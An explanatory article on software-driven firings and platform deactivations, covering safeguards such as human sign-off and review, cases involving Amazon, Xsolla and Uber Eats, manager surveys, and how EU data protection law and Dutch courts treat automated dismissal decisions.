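# Human sign-off and the right to contest when software fires workers

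## What is an automated termination, and where can a safeguard act on it?

An automated termination ends a person's job or access to paid work, with software doing much of what a manager once did by gathering the evidence, judging it or carrying out the decision. Employers use such software on their staff, and ride-hailing, delivery and online-task platforms use it on workers they mostly class as self-employed. Lawmakers have responded with rules on who must make the decision, what the worker must be told about it and how the worker can contest it. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (Convention 193).

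Algorithmic management software is widespread. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, a legal commentary on the treaty, cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers worked in firms with at least one algorithmic management tool, and the average across the European countries surveyed was 79%. Those tools include ordinary scheduling and time-tracking software, so the figures don't measure how common automated firing is.

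### The steps of a termination

A hypothetical courier delivers meals through an app. One restaurant makes couriers wait in a car park on the next street, so on several orders the phone's location does not match the restaurant's address. On Monday the platform's fraud software flags the account because of the mismatch. On Tuesday the courier can't log in, and two days' earnings are still unpaid. The courier writes to complain, and on Friday the platform replies with a form letter stating that it has reviewed the account and its decision is final.

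| Step | In the courier's case | Safeguards that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The app logs location, timing and complaints | Limits on data; consultation with workers' representatives |
| Flag or score | Software marks the account as probable fraud | Testing of the system for error and bias |
| Recommendation | Software proposes closing the account | Corroboration |
| Sign-off | A clerk clicks "approve", or nobody looks | Ban on solely automated decisions; human sign-off |
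| Execution | The app blocks the login and holds back pay | Advance notice |
| Notice of reasons | A form letter | Explanation |
| Appeal | The courier's complaint | Human review |
| Remedy | None | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation |

The fraud software is an automated decision system (ADS), software that produces a score, classification or recommendation which assists or replaces a human decision. *SB 947* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, groups workplace ADS by function. Some rank workers by productivity or customer ratings, some predict behaviour such as quitting or joining a union, and some issue instructions in real time. The analysis also describes a company whose van cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers their bonuses. The error began when the cameras misinterpreted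 what happened on the road, and it affected every later step.

Consultation can act as a safeguard before the software has flagged anyone. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, extends consultation of workers' representatives to decisions likely to introduce or substantially change such systems. The representatives may bring an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. If couriers' representatives had seen the location rule beforehand, they might have pointed out the problem with the car park.

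Once the software flags a worker, the safeguards apply to the individual case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person had a real influence on the outcome. Human sign-off requires a person to make or approve the decision before it takes effect. Under the EU's directive, for example, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account.

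Corroboration is a separate duty from sign-off and takes more work. It means checking the system's output against evidence before acting on it, which in the courier's case would mean looking at a map and perhaps calling the restaurant. A clerk can sign off without doing either. The risk is what psychologists call automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A rule that requires sign-off but not corroboration allows the clerk to do this.

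The remaining safeguards come after the lockout, or at best on the same day. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a written explanation should give the main reasons and the factors that materially influenced the decision, such as cancellations, location or fraud indicators. The courier's form letter gives none of these. In human review, a person re-examines the decision afterwards, usually at the worker's request. De Stefano interprets the treaty to mean that the reviewer must be able to hear the worker's account, examine the facts and reverse the outcome, and that a second automated pass over the same data would not count. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and the ILO text itself is looser, calling only for "appropriate human involvement".

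Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, answer them and have the decision changed. It depends on explanation, review and remedy, and if any one of these is missing, the other two are of little use. A courier who does not know that location data caused the flag will not know to mention the car park, and a reviewer who believes the courier but has no power to reopen the account cannot reverse the termination.

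### Dismissal, deactivation, suspension and layoff

An employer dismisses an employee by ending an employment contract. A platform deactivates a worker by closing or suspending their account, which ends or interrupts their income from it. The worker may have no employment contract, and the platform may describe the deactivation as closing a customer-like account under its terms of service. The effect on the worker can still be close to a firing. De Stefano points out that losing an account can immediately cut off a worker's income, along with their accumulated ratings, access to clients and the value of investments such as a vehicle.

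A temporary suspension keeps the contract in force, often while the company investigates, but a worker paid per delivery loses income just as they would if the account were closed. A platform can also act less visibly, leaving the account open but sending it fewer jobs or only bad ones. The European Union's directive covers account restrictions and "any other decision of equivalent detriment". Convention 193 does not mention restrictions, though De Stefano would read "suspension" broadly enough to include blocked access to tasks and algorithmic downgrading.

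Employers usually make mass layoffs for business reasons, not because of anything a particular worker did, even when software picks the names. The US WARN Act and its state versions require advance written warning of large job cuts, called mass-layoff notice. The federal act applies to employers with at least 100 employees and California's version to those with at least 75, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' note *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). In the EU, employers must consult before a collective redundancy, which means dismissals above a set number for reasons unrelated to the individual workers. A company that removes one courier for suspected fraud doesn't have to give mass-layoff notice or consult under these rules.

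Which law applies depends on how the event and the worker are classified. California's SB 947, a 2026 statute on discipline and firing by software, is an example. In June 2026 the bill still protected independent contractors and covered deactivation. The final amendments, set out in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), changed "worker" to "employee" and removed deactivation from the main duties, so a courier whom the law treats as a contractor most likely gets nothing from it.

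The algorithmic-management rules in the European Union's directive protect people who do platform work whatever their contract calls them, although its rights to explanation and review exclude self-employed workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation. The directive also presumes an employment relationship where the facts indicate direction and control, and the platform must then prove otherwise. A courier who is found to be an employee is also protected by dismissal law. The lockout itself can help establish employment, because a platform's power to deactivate is one of the facts that may indicate control, as De Stefano notes of the similar rule in Convention 193.

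An ordinary warehouse employee scored by much the same software falls outside both the directive and the treaty because the warehouse is not a digital labour platform. The main criticism in Wolters Kluwer's commentary is that workers under comparable automated control get different safeguards depending on the kind of organisation they work for. The treaty's reach is also uncertain for now, because it binds only states that ratify it and comes into force twelve months after the second ratification.

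### Whether a firing needs a reason

Every US state except Montana presumes that a job is at-will. NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, defines this as meaning that an employer can end the job at any time, for any reason except an illegal one, or for none. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025) lists discrimination and retaliation for reporting unsafe practices among the illegal reasons. It adds that the at-will rule may not apply to people with a signed contract, a union agreement or a public-sector job. Since 1987, Montana has required good cause to fire a worker who has completed a probationary period, and it limits damages to four years' lost wages.

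Most other countries let employers dismiss only for cause. European lawyers call this protection against unfair or unjustified dismissal, and Article 30 of the *EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* gives every worker a right to it. The article defers to "Union law and national laws and practices", so national law sets most of the details. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights publishes both the article and the national provisions. Portugal's constitution prohibits dismissal without just cause, and Slovakia's guarantees protection against arbitrary dismissal.

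This difference affects how much a procedural right protects a worker, even when the human check is equally thorough. Suppose software flags a shop assistant for theft, and a manager checks the footage and finds that the software mistook one person for another. In Portugal, the employer no longer has just cause, and if it dismisses the assistant anyway, it will have to defend the dismissal in court without a theft to justify it. In Texas, the same employer may still dismiss the assistant immediately and without giving a reason, unless a contract, union agreement or anti-discrimination law prevents it.

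Procedure still has value under at-will employment. An employer that wants to keep honest staff has its own motive to act on the correction. An explanation can also reveal an illegal reason for the firing, such as a score that marked people down for disability leave, and the assistant then has a claim even under at-will employment.

Self-employed couriers fall outside both systems and must rely on their contracts and any protection that platform law adds. Convention 193 requires states to prohibit deactivation on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". De Stefano argues that this covers groundless and arbitrary deactivations, because good faith also binds the parties to commercial contracts. If national courts accept that reading, self-employed workers would have something close to a good-reason rule. If courts instead take "unlawful" to mean only a breach of a specific statute, platforms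 could deactivate these workers almost at will.

### Software that recommends, decides or executes

Some systems give a manager a score or a proposed sanction, and the manager chooses what to do. Others make the decision, as when a platform's rule closes any account whose fraud score passes a threshold. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because if a manager approves every recommendation, the software is in effect deciding. A 2025 ResumeBuilder poll suggests that 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and that a fifth of those, or 12% of all managers, let it make final decisions with no human input. Those decisions include raises as well as terminations. A labour-led coalition campaigning for the bill, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites these poll results.

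Laws differ on how much automation a decision must involve before their safeguards apply. Suppose a clerk spent ten seconds approving the courier's lockout. The European Union's directive would apply, because it covers systems that "take or support" decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply only if the clerk had no real influence on the decision. Convention 193 gives rights to explanation and review when an automated system has "generated" the decision. Bot Populi, a commentary site, objects that this wording leaves it unclear whether workers can challenge decisions that mix automation with human discretion.

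An AI agent can carry out more of the chain, because it uses tools and accounts to complete tasks of many steps rather than only giving advice. With the right permissions, one agent could pull the courier's delivery logs, write up the finding, close the account, stop the payment and draft Friday's letter. In an older kind of firm, different people in personnel, IT and payroll do those jobs, and any of them might notice something wrong. Definitions lag behind here as well. California's definition of an ADS leaves out "identity and access management tools", the software that grants and revokes logins. That exclusion makes sense for a tool that only follows instructions, but much less for an agent that both judges the worker and revokes the login.

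### When a safeguard constrains

A safeguard constrains automated termination if it changes which terminations happen, or if it undoes wrong ones quickly enough to matter. Calling the restaurant to check a flag meets this test, but having a clerk approve every flag does not, because the same people lose their accounts as before. A full and honest statement of reasons from an office that cannot reinstate anyone also fails because the courier stays out of work, though it informs the courier and may be useful as evidence in a later lawsuit.

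How quickly a platform needs to review a termination depends on how long the worker can go without the income. The European Union's directive requires a platform to answer a request for review within two weeks, so if the courier asks on the Friday, the reply can come as late as seventeen days after the lockout. A separate deadline, for correcting a decision that infringed the worker's rights, runs from the decision itself and falls three days earlier. A courier with savings or a second app can wait that long, but one who rents a scooter by the week may already have returned it.

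The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide when applying the test to real systems, although it is the most obvious number to use. It can be high because reviewers are doing their job or because the software flags many innocent people, and low because the flags are accurate, reviewers dismiss valid appeals, or workers give up before appealing. Some of a safeguard's effect may also never show up in appeals. A platform that has to justify every lockout in writing may set its fraud threshold higher, so some couriers who would have been locked out keep working and have nothing to appeal. Reviewers can also reinstate real fraudsters, so not every changed decision is an improvement. Better evidence compares what happened with what would have happened without the safeguard, for example by giving reviewers the same cases with and without the machine's advice, or by tracking deactivations before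 and after a new rule.

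## What have automated firings and deactivations looked like so far?

Four widely reported cases date from 2017 to 2021, before most managers had access to a general-purpose chatbot. Two involve Amazon, one a Russian payments company, and one an Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire. The companies may have changed their systems since, but the cases are still useful because each revealed some details of how these systems work that employers normally keep private.

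### Amazon's warehouse productivity system

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a US federal labour agency, after a dismissed warehouse worker complained to it. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one site between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity or quality targets. The Verge, which obtained the letter and reported on it in April 2019, put the number at about 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of the workforce at the Baltimore site. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees had "turned over" for productivity-related reasons, and said terminations had fallen over the previous two years.

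The system measured how fast each person worked and how long they went without scanning a package, which Amazon called "time off task". The lawyer wrote that Amazon monitored productivity this way at all its North American fulfilment centres. According to the lawyer, the system issued warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", and automatically ended a worker's employment after several warnings. But KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* adds that managers went round every day to ask about gaps such as bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them.

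Amazon rejected this account once it became public. The company said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees, and told KUOW that it was correcting the record with the labour board. Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity* reports that, according to Amazon, supervisors can override the process. The article also mentions retraining for workers in the bottom 5% who miss the required rate.

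In both versions, software identifies the workers who fall short and starts the process, and a supervisor can step in. They differ over what happens when the supervisor does nothing. In the lawyer's version, the worker lost the job by default, while in the spokesperson's, somebody had to agree to each dismissal. Amazon's statements don't make clear who that was or what they checked. The press reports include no figure for how often supervisors stepped in, or for how many of the 300 had a good excuse that a scanner could not record.

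### Amazon Flex

Amazon Flex, an app-based service that began in 2015, pays subcontracted drivers to deliver parcels. Engadget's *Amazon is reportedly using algorithms to fire Flex delivery drivers* summarises a 2021 Bloomberg investigation, which found that algorithms monitored these drivers and fired them with little human intervention. The app rated each driver as Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. One driver's rating fell after a nail in her tyre forced her to stop delivering. She brought her rating back up to Great over several weeks, but Amazon later closed her account for violating its terms of service.

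Drivers had ten days to appeal, and those who lost could take the case to arbitration for $200, according to The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans*. Drivers and anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the email replies seemed automated and that appeals rarely succeeded. An Amazon spokesperson told The Batch that human managers review drivers whom the system flags for poor performance, and that an algorithm does not make the final decision.

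This is weaker evidence than the Baltimore letter. The driver's story suggests that the rating system, like the warehouse scanners, recorded a delay without its cause. But the stated reason for closing her account was different, and the tyre may have played no part. These accounts don't show how many drivers Amazon deactivated or how many of them appealed. Drivers who won their accounts back also had less reason to talk to a reporter.

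### Xsolla

Xsolla, which handles payments for video games, dismissed around 150 people from its office in Perm, Russia, in August 2021. In a letter translated in Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021), the chief executive, Aleksandr Agapitov, told them that "my big data team" had analysed their activity in Gmail, chats, documents, dashboards and the office tools Jira and Confluence, and had "tagged you as unengaged and unproductive employees". The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* reported that 147 people out of about 500 were dismissed and that staff had not known about the system.

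People had already decided to make cuts before software picked the names. WN Hub's *Xsolla cites growth rate slowdown as reason for layoffs* describes a press conference at which Agapitov said that growth had fallen below 40%, that the company wanted to cut its wage bill by a tenth, and that its leaders had chosen the employees with the lowest scores. The dismissals were therefore a business layoff, but the letter also accused each employee of not always being at work when working remotely.

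Agapitov also disclosed that the scores left out time spent in Git and in the IDE, the tools in which programmers store and write code. A programmer who wrote code all day and rarely used the chats could therefore look idle. Game World Observer quoted Alyona Vladimirskaya, a Russian HR expert, who called measuring people by their time online instead of their results outdated and ineffective.

Agapitov told Forbes Russia that 60 of the people on the list might stay after talks with their managers. If all 60 did, managers who knew the work overturned about two-fifths of the software's choices, although they may have kept some people for reasons unrelated to the scores. It is unclear how many stayed. Two weeks later, Game World Observer's *Former Xsolla programmer sues CEO Aleksandr Agapitov seeking reinstatement* (2021) still reported more than 150 dismissals. The programmer was asking a court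 in Perm for the job back, lost salary and a million roubles (about $13,500) in moral damages. Xsolla had promised departing workers four to six months' salary in severance pay.

### Manjang v Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, started delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. According to Manjang, Uber emailed him at 9.13 p.m. on 30 April 2021 to suspend him permanently for sharing his account. Just before midnight, a second message said he had failed a facial recognition check. He denied sharing the account, wrote that the algorithm appeared to be racist, and asked for a person to look at the photos. By eleven the next morning, an agent had assured him that Uber would never discriminate, and Uber had confirmed the suspension.

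Manjang claimed race discrimination, assuming that software had failed to recognise his face. The judge summarised Uber's different account in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others* (2022). Uber said that couriers could choose whether a computer or a person checked their selfie against their profile photo. A courier who chose human review failed if at least two of three specialists rejected the match, and a selfie that failed the computer check also went to three human reviewers. Between September 2020 and April 2021 Manjang went through 43 checks. He passed all 36 that he sent to the computer and failed one of the seven that he sent to people, on 1 December 2020. In late April 2021, Uber's systems flagged four login attempts whose times and places suggested that more than one person might be using the account, which triggered the deactivation.

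So if Uber was right, people made the mistake about his face, and software made a separate judgement about his logins. Uber also admitted mishandling what came next. Manjang's complaint should have gone to an independent review team but went to a support team that had no access to the facial verification records and sent him standard replies. Uber could not establish what review, if any, lay behind Ken's message. When somebody examined the case, the December selfie was no longer available, so Uber could not confirm the failed check. It reopened the account on 16 September 2021, 139 days after closing it, without telling him. Press reports that he planned to sue prompted Uber to look more closely. It then recovered the selfie and concluded that the photo was dark but probably showed him.

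This account was never tested at trial. Manjang's lawyers argued that Uber's log of checks was incomplete because it left out failed attempts. Uber's witness replied that those were technical failures, which could not lead to deactivation. The judge had seen no documents about the suspicious logins and called the log "only one piece of the puzzle". Both sides accepted that Uber had not given Manjang the correct reasons at the time. In July 2022 the judge refused to throw out the claim and allowed Manjang to argue in the alternative that the human checks were also biased.

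The judge largely confirmed that decision in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others* (2023). By then, the tribunal had set aside seventeen days in November 2024 for the full hearing. The parties settled in March 2024. BCLP's *UK HR Two-Minute Monthly* (2024) notes that, as a result, no tribunal will rule in this case on whether the software was biased.

An Uber representative quoted in BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* defended the identity check by saying it "includes robust human review". Human review did not prevent the error in Manjang's case. Uber itself said that the reviewers who saw the December selfie probably got it wrong, and that the staff who answered his messages could not see it. Baroness Falkner, then chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the watchdog that helped fund the case, objected that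 Uber had given Manjang no warning of the deactivation and no clear and effective way to challenge the technology.

### Chatbots and more recent evidence

In Europe, the dispute over automated deactivation has continued under data protection law. Most recently, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

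Managers can now automate part of a dismissal without buying a special system, for example by pasting two performance reviews into a general-purpose chatbot and asking which employee to let go. These dismissals are harder to document than earlier automated ones. Amazon's system generated a warning each time it counted a worker as too slow, so a lawyer could later describe the process to a labour board. A chatbot conversation on a manager's personal account may leave no record that the worker, or even the employer, can find.

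The ResumeBuilder poll that supporters of California's SB 947 cite is weak evidence about firing. ResumeBuilder offers résumé-writing tools to job seekers, and striking results bring it publicity. The poll does not separate raises from terminations, so a manager who lets software calculate annual raises could count the same as one who lets it choose whom to dismiss. Managers may also mean very different things when they say that AI made the "final decision".

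### What surveys of managers show

The OECD's survey is better evidence, though it doesn't measure dismissals either. The OECD published the results in February 2025 as *Algorithmic management in the workplace* and summarised them in a policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Researchers asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States which of fifteen kinds of software their firms provided. Four kinds instruct workers (by allocating schedules, for instance), seven monitor them and four evaluate them. The OECD describes the data as representative.

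The survey item closest to firing is software that sanctions poor performance. Across the six countries, 14% of managers reported it, compared with 23% for software that rewards good performance. Use of any evaluation tool ranged from 90% in the United States to 11% in Japan, and averaged 35% in the four European countries.

The 14% does not measure the share of firms that fire by software, because a sanction may be a warning or a lost bonus, and the tools need not involve AI. The figure could also miss cases. Xsolla drew on records from ordinary office tools, and a manager at such a firm might have reported only monitoring software until the day the dismissal letter went out.

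Nearly two-thirds of managers who used these tools reported at least one concern about them. The most common was unclear accountability after a wrong decision, at 28%, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. This matters for human sign-off because a manager who cannot follow a recommendation has little basis for rejecting it. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, but the OECD says researchers still need to assess whether such measures work.

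Other surveys give very different estimates. EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, cites two in which algorithmic management affects 42.3% and 51.3% of EU workers, and a third in which only 14.5% of firms use it. The surveys differ in their wording and in whether they count workers or firms. EPRS also concludes that most current systems assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. This fits the Amazon and Uber cases, where people had some role at nearly every step.

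### The employers' case for automation

Employers use this software to act quickly as well as to save managers' time. If someone has stolen or borrowed a courier's account, the platform does not know who is going to customers' homes, and the risk continues while a reviewer checks the case. Fraud also hurts other workers. On Flex, some people used bots to book delivery shifts, called blocks, before other drivers could. Amazon Flex (2025) reported that it had reduced the number of blocks taken by bots by more than 98% in a year, using a dedicated team, machine-learning detection, tougher CAPTCHA tests and legal action against bot sellers.

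That is Amazon's own figure, from a page it wrote for its drivers. It doesn't separate the effect of automated detection from that of the other measures, or show how many honest drivers the detection system caught. Still, some threats move too fast for a person to approve every block beforehand. That justifies locking an account first and checking it straight afterwards, but not what happened to Manjang, whose account stayed closed for more than four months while his complaint sat with the wrong team.

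Employers also argue that software is more consistent. Two supervisors may treat the same slow week differently, perhaps because one of them likes the worker, whereas a fixed rule treats everyone alike. Evil HR Lady's *Amazon Fires Hundreds via Computer Algorithm. I'm Okay with That* (2019) accepts automated firing in warehouses because packing boxes has a clear measure of productivity, although its author usually insists on keeping people in human resources. The argument is persuasive for counting boxes but less so for working out why a count is low, which is why Amazon sent managers to ask about bathroom breaks. A fixed rule also applies its mistakes to everyone it covers. If one manager at Xsolla had forgotten that programmers spend their time writing code, the error would have affected one team, but the scoring system applied it to everybody.

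Human managers can also be biased. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 partly because they believed it would hold back tools that can help combat bias in decisions, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly believed that the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

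Manjang's case gives employers some unexpected support. According to Uber's figures, the software accepted his face 36 times out of 36, while human reviewers rejected it one time in seven, probably wrongly. His own lawyers argued that people are known to have difficulty recognising faces of another race. But one man's selfies can't show which method is fairer, and Microsoft, which supplied the software, has admitted that its facial recognition is less accurate for people from ethnic minorities. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same large set of photos and count the errors for each group. Uber offered no such comparison in its defence.

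### What the record cannot show

All four cases became public through a leak, a lawsuit or workers' complaints to reporters, so they are a poor sample. Disputed and mistaken decisions are probably over-represented, because people who think their dismissal was fair seldom go to court or to a journalist. But many wrongly dismissed workers never appear in the record. Xsolla's staff learned about the scoring system only because Agapitov told them, and a more discreet employer could have used the same list and blamed the layoffs on the slowdown. A trade union and a public watchdog paid for Manjang's case, and a courier without that help would probably have given up long before Uber explained itself.

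Calculating an error rate for automated terminations requires knowing how many there were and how many were wrong. The Baltimore letter gives a total for one warehouse, but not how many of those dismissals were mistaken. Uber's pleadings describe one probable mistake in detail, but not how many other couriers lost their accounts in the same way. Surveys of workers fill only part of the gap, including a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly half of the platform workers who reported a deactivation were later cleared.

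The cases also leave it unclear how much people were involved in the decisions, which is what most of the new laws regulate. Amazon's lawyer and its spokesperson contradicted each other about whether supervisors took part in dismissals. Uber's messages to Manjang conflicted with what it told the tribunal, and the case settled before a full hearing could establish which account was true. The companies are best placed to resolve this. They could publish how many workers their software flagged, how many of those cases a person examined before the worker lost access, and how many decisions the reviewers changed.

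## When does EU data protection law treat a firing as the machine's own decision?

The GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when the decision seriously affects them. It applies whatever the type of contract, so a warehouse employee and a self-employed courier can both rely on it. Their cases usually depend on what a person did, if anything, before the worker lost the job, and Amazon and Uber gave conflicting accounts of this.

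### What Article 22 covers

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person approved it. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". Human oversight has to be more than a token gesture, so the person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the usual starting point for judging whether a human check was real.

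They suggest how Article 22 would apply to the system that Amazon's lawyer described in Baltimore, which fired workers unless a supervisor intervened. A supervisor who looks into a warning and lets it stand has probably made a decision. If the supervisor never opens the file, the power to intervene has had no effect on the case, and the software has most likely made the decision alone. Two workers fired through the same system in the same week could therefore have different rights.

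The decision must also have a legal effect on the worker or affect them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract, and a permanent deactivation has a similarly significant effect. Temporary suspensions are harder to classify, and Dutch authorities have reached different conclusions about them. It is even less clear whether Article 22 covers a courier who keeps their account but gets slightly worse jobs, because the harm builds up over many small decisions.

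Three exceptions allow solely automated decisions with serious effects. One is the worker's explicit consent, but regulators doubt that workers can give it freely when refusing might cost them the job. Another applies where EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the people affected. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example, but a platform looking for fraud still needs a law that permits the decision.

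The exception most useful to employers covers decisions that are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company can't use this exception if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, but an employer with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to make a shortlist. A platform that receives thousands of fraud alerts a day could make a similar argument for blocking accounts briefly. It would struggle to justify permanent removals this way, since they are rarer and a person has time to review each one.

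A company that relies on consent or contract to justify an automated firing must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved, a duty that the EU's Court of Justice spelled out in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as biometric data from an automated face check.

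If an employer persuades a court that a person had real influence on the decision to fire a worker, Article 22 does not apply, and the worker cannot rely on its rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. This gives employers a strong reason to put somebody in the process and then overstate that person's role. The worker may still have other rights under employment law or elsewhere in the GDPR, such as the right to see their data and correct errors in it.

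Compliance with Article 22 also doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. Software can breach it by closing a worker's account on its own, even if it correctly identified the worker as a thief. A manager who investigates carelessly and dismisses an honest worker may still comply. The drafters assumed that a person with real influence over the decision would catch enough mistakes to be worth the delay.

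### When a score counts as the decision

In many firms, software produces a score and a manager acts on it. The employer can then argue that the manager made the decision and the software only informed it. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this argument in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a bank turned down an applicant identified in court papers as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden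 asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe them no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which companies must respect even if nobody invokes it.

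*SCHUFA* was about lending, but its wording about terminating a contract fits dismissals too. Suppose a delivery platform buys fraud scores from an outside company. A manager receives a score of 92 out of 100 for one courier, with no supporting evidence, and closes the account. Managers there nearly always do this when a score is above 90. Under *SCHUFA*, the score itself is very likely a decision, even though a manager closed the account. It would be lawful only under one of the exceptions, and the courier could ask for the logic behind it.

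The courier would still need to know whom to ask. SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, which made it a "controller" with its own duties under the GDPR. Many sellers of workplace software process data only on the employer's instructions, which leaves the employer responsible for the score.

The ruling's effect is less certain when the employer builds the scoring system itself. An employer could argue that the judges were closing a gap that arises when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision, and that no such gap exists when one company does both. The worker could reply that the court gave "decision" a broad meaning, and that an employer shouldn't escape it by moving the software in-house. This disagreement may matter less if the manager follows the score without checking anything, because a court can then conclude that the manager had no real influence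 and that the decision was solely automated.

It is harder to say how strongly a manager has to rely on the score. Suppose a manager reviews 100 high scores and closes 97 accounts. The manager may have approved nearly everything without looking, or may have read the trip records, called the couriers and found that the software was usually right. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a court needs to know what evidence the manager saw besides the score, how long each case took, whether the worker had a chance to respond and what happened when the manager disagreed. Eight months before *SCHUFA*, a Dutch appeal court based a ruling against Uber on evidence of this kind.

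### The Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola

Drivers from Britain and Portugal brought their cases in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there. They had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British trade union, and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. Some of the cases were against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain.

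In one of three cases that the Amsterdam District Court decided on 11 March 2021, four drivers said that Uber's software had deactivated them for alleged fraud, such as manipulating the driver app. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account permanently. The court believed Uber and found that the deactivations were not solely automated. It accepted that software alone had imposed a temporary block after the first fraud signal, but held that the block had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. The court still ordered Uber to give some of the drivers the data behind the accusations, because they could not otherwise check whether the accusations were true.

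Ola's case concerned a smaller penalty. Its software deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it treated as invalid, and no person took part. The court held that these deductions were automated decisions under Article 22 and ordered Ola to explain how it made them. At this stage, drivers had stronger rights over a pay deduction than over the loss of their accounts, because Uber had described a role for two employees in its decisions, while Ola's deductions involved no one.

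In another Amsterdam judgment, made public in April 2021, the court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, five from Britain and one from Portugal, and to pay them compensation, with daily penalties if it delayed. But Uber had not appeared in court, so this was a default judgment. Nobody had contested the drivers' account, and under Dutch law a judge normally grants an undefended claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded. Uber said it had only just learned of the case and would ask the court to set the judgment aside. The order shows that a Dutch court was willing to reinstate drivers, but it is poor evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

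The four drivers from the March case appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the finding on human involvement. Uber again pointed to its risk team in Kraków, Poland, but the judges concluded that the company had not shown the team's part to be much more than a "purely symbolic" act.

The judges reached this conclusion because Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and had not shown that any of them talked to the drivers before closing the accounts. The drivers had received standard messages with little detail about what they were accused of. Uber's procedure required two employees to agree, but if both see only the software's output and neither hears from the driver, the second is likely to repeat any mistake the first makes.

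Uber held nearly all the evidence about its reviewers' work, so the appeal court expected Uber to explain that work and found its explanation insufficient. The court didn't have to find that the reviewers were careless. This helps workers a great deal, because a driver in Birmingham can't find out what happened in an office in Kraków. But a company with good records might win on similar facts. The judgment that Uber failed to prove a real review is also weaker evidence of what the reviewers did than watching them work would be.

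Uber and Ola also argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The fraud concern is reasonable, because a driver who knows how many cancelled trips trigger a flag can stop just short of that number. But the appeal court held that refusing any useful explanation was disproportionate, given how badly an unexplained dismissal harms a worker. A platform can often tell a driver which trips looked suspicious, and why, without publishing its thresholds or source code.

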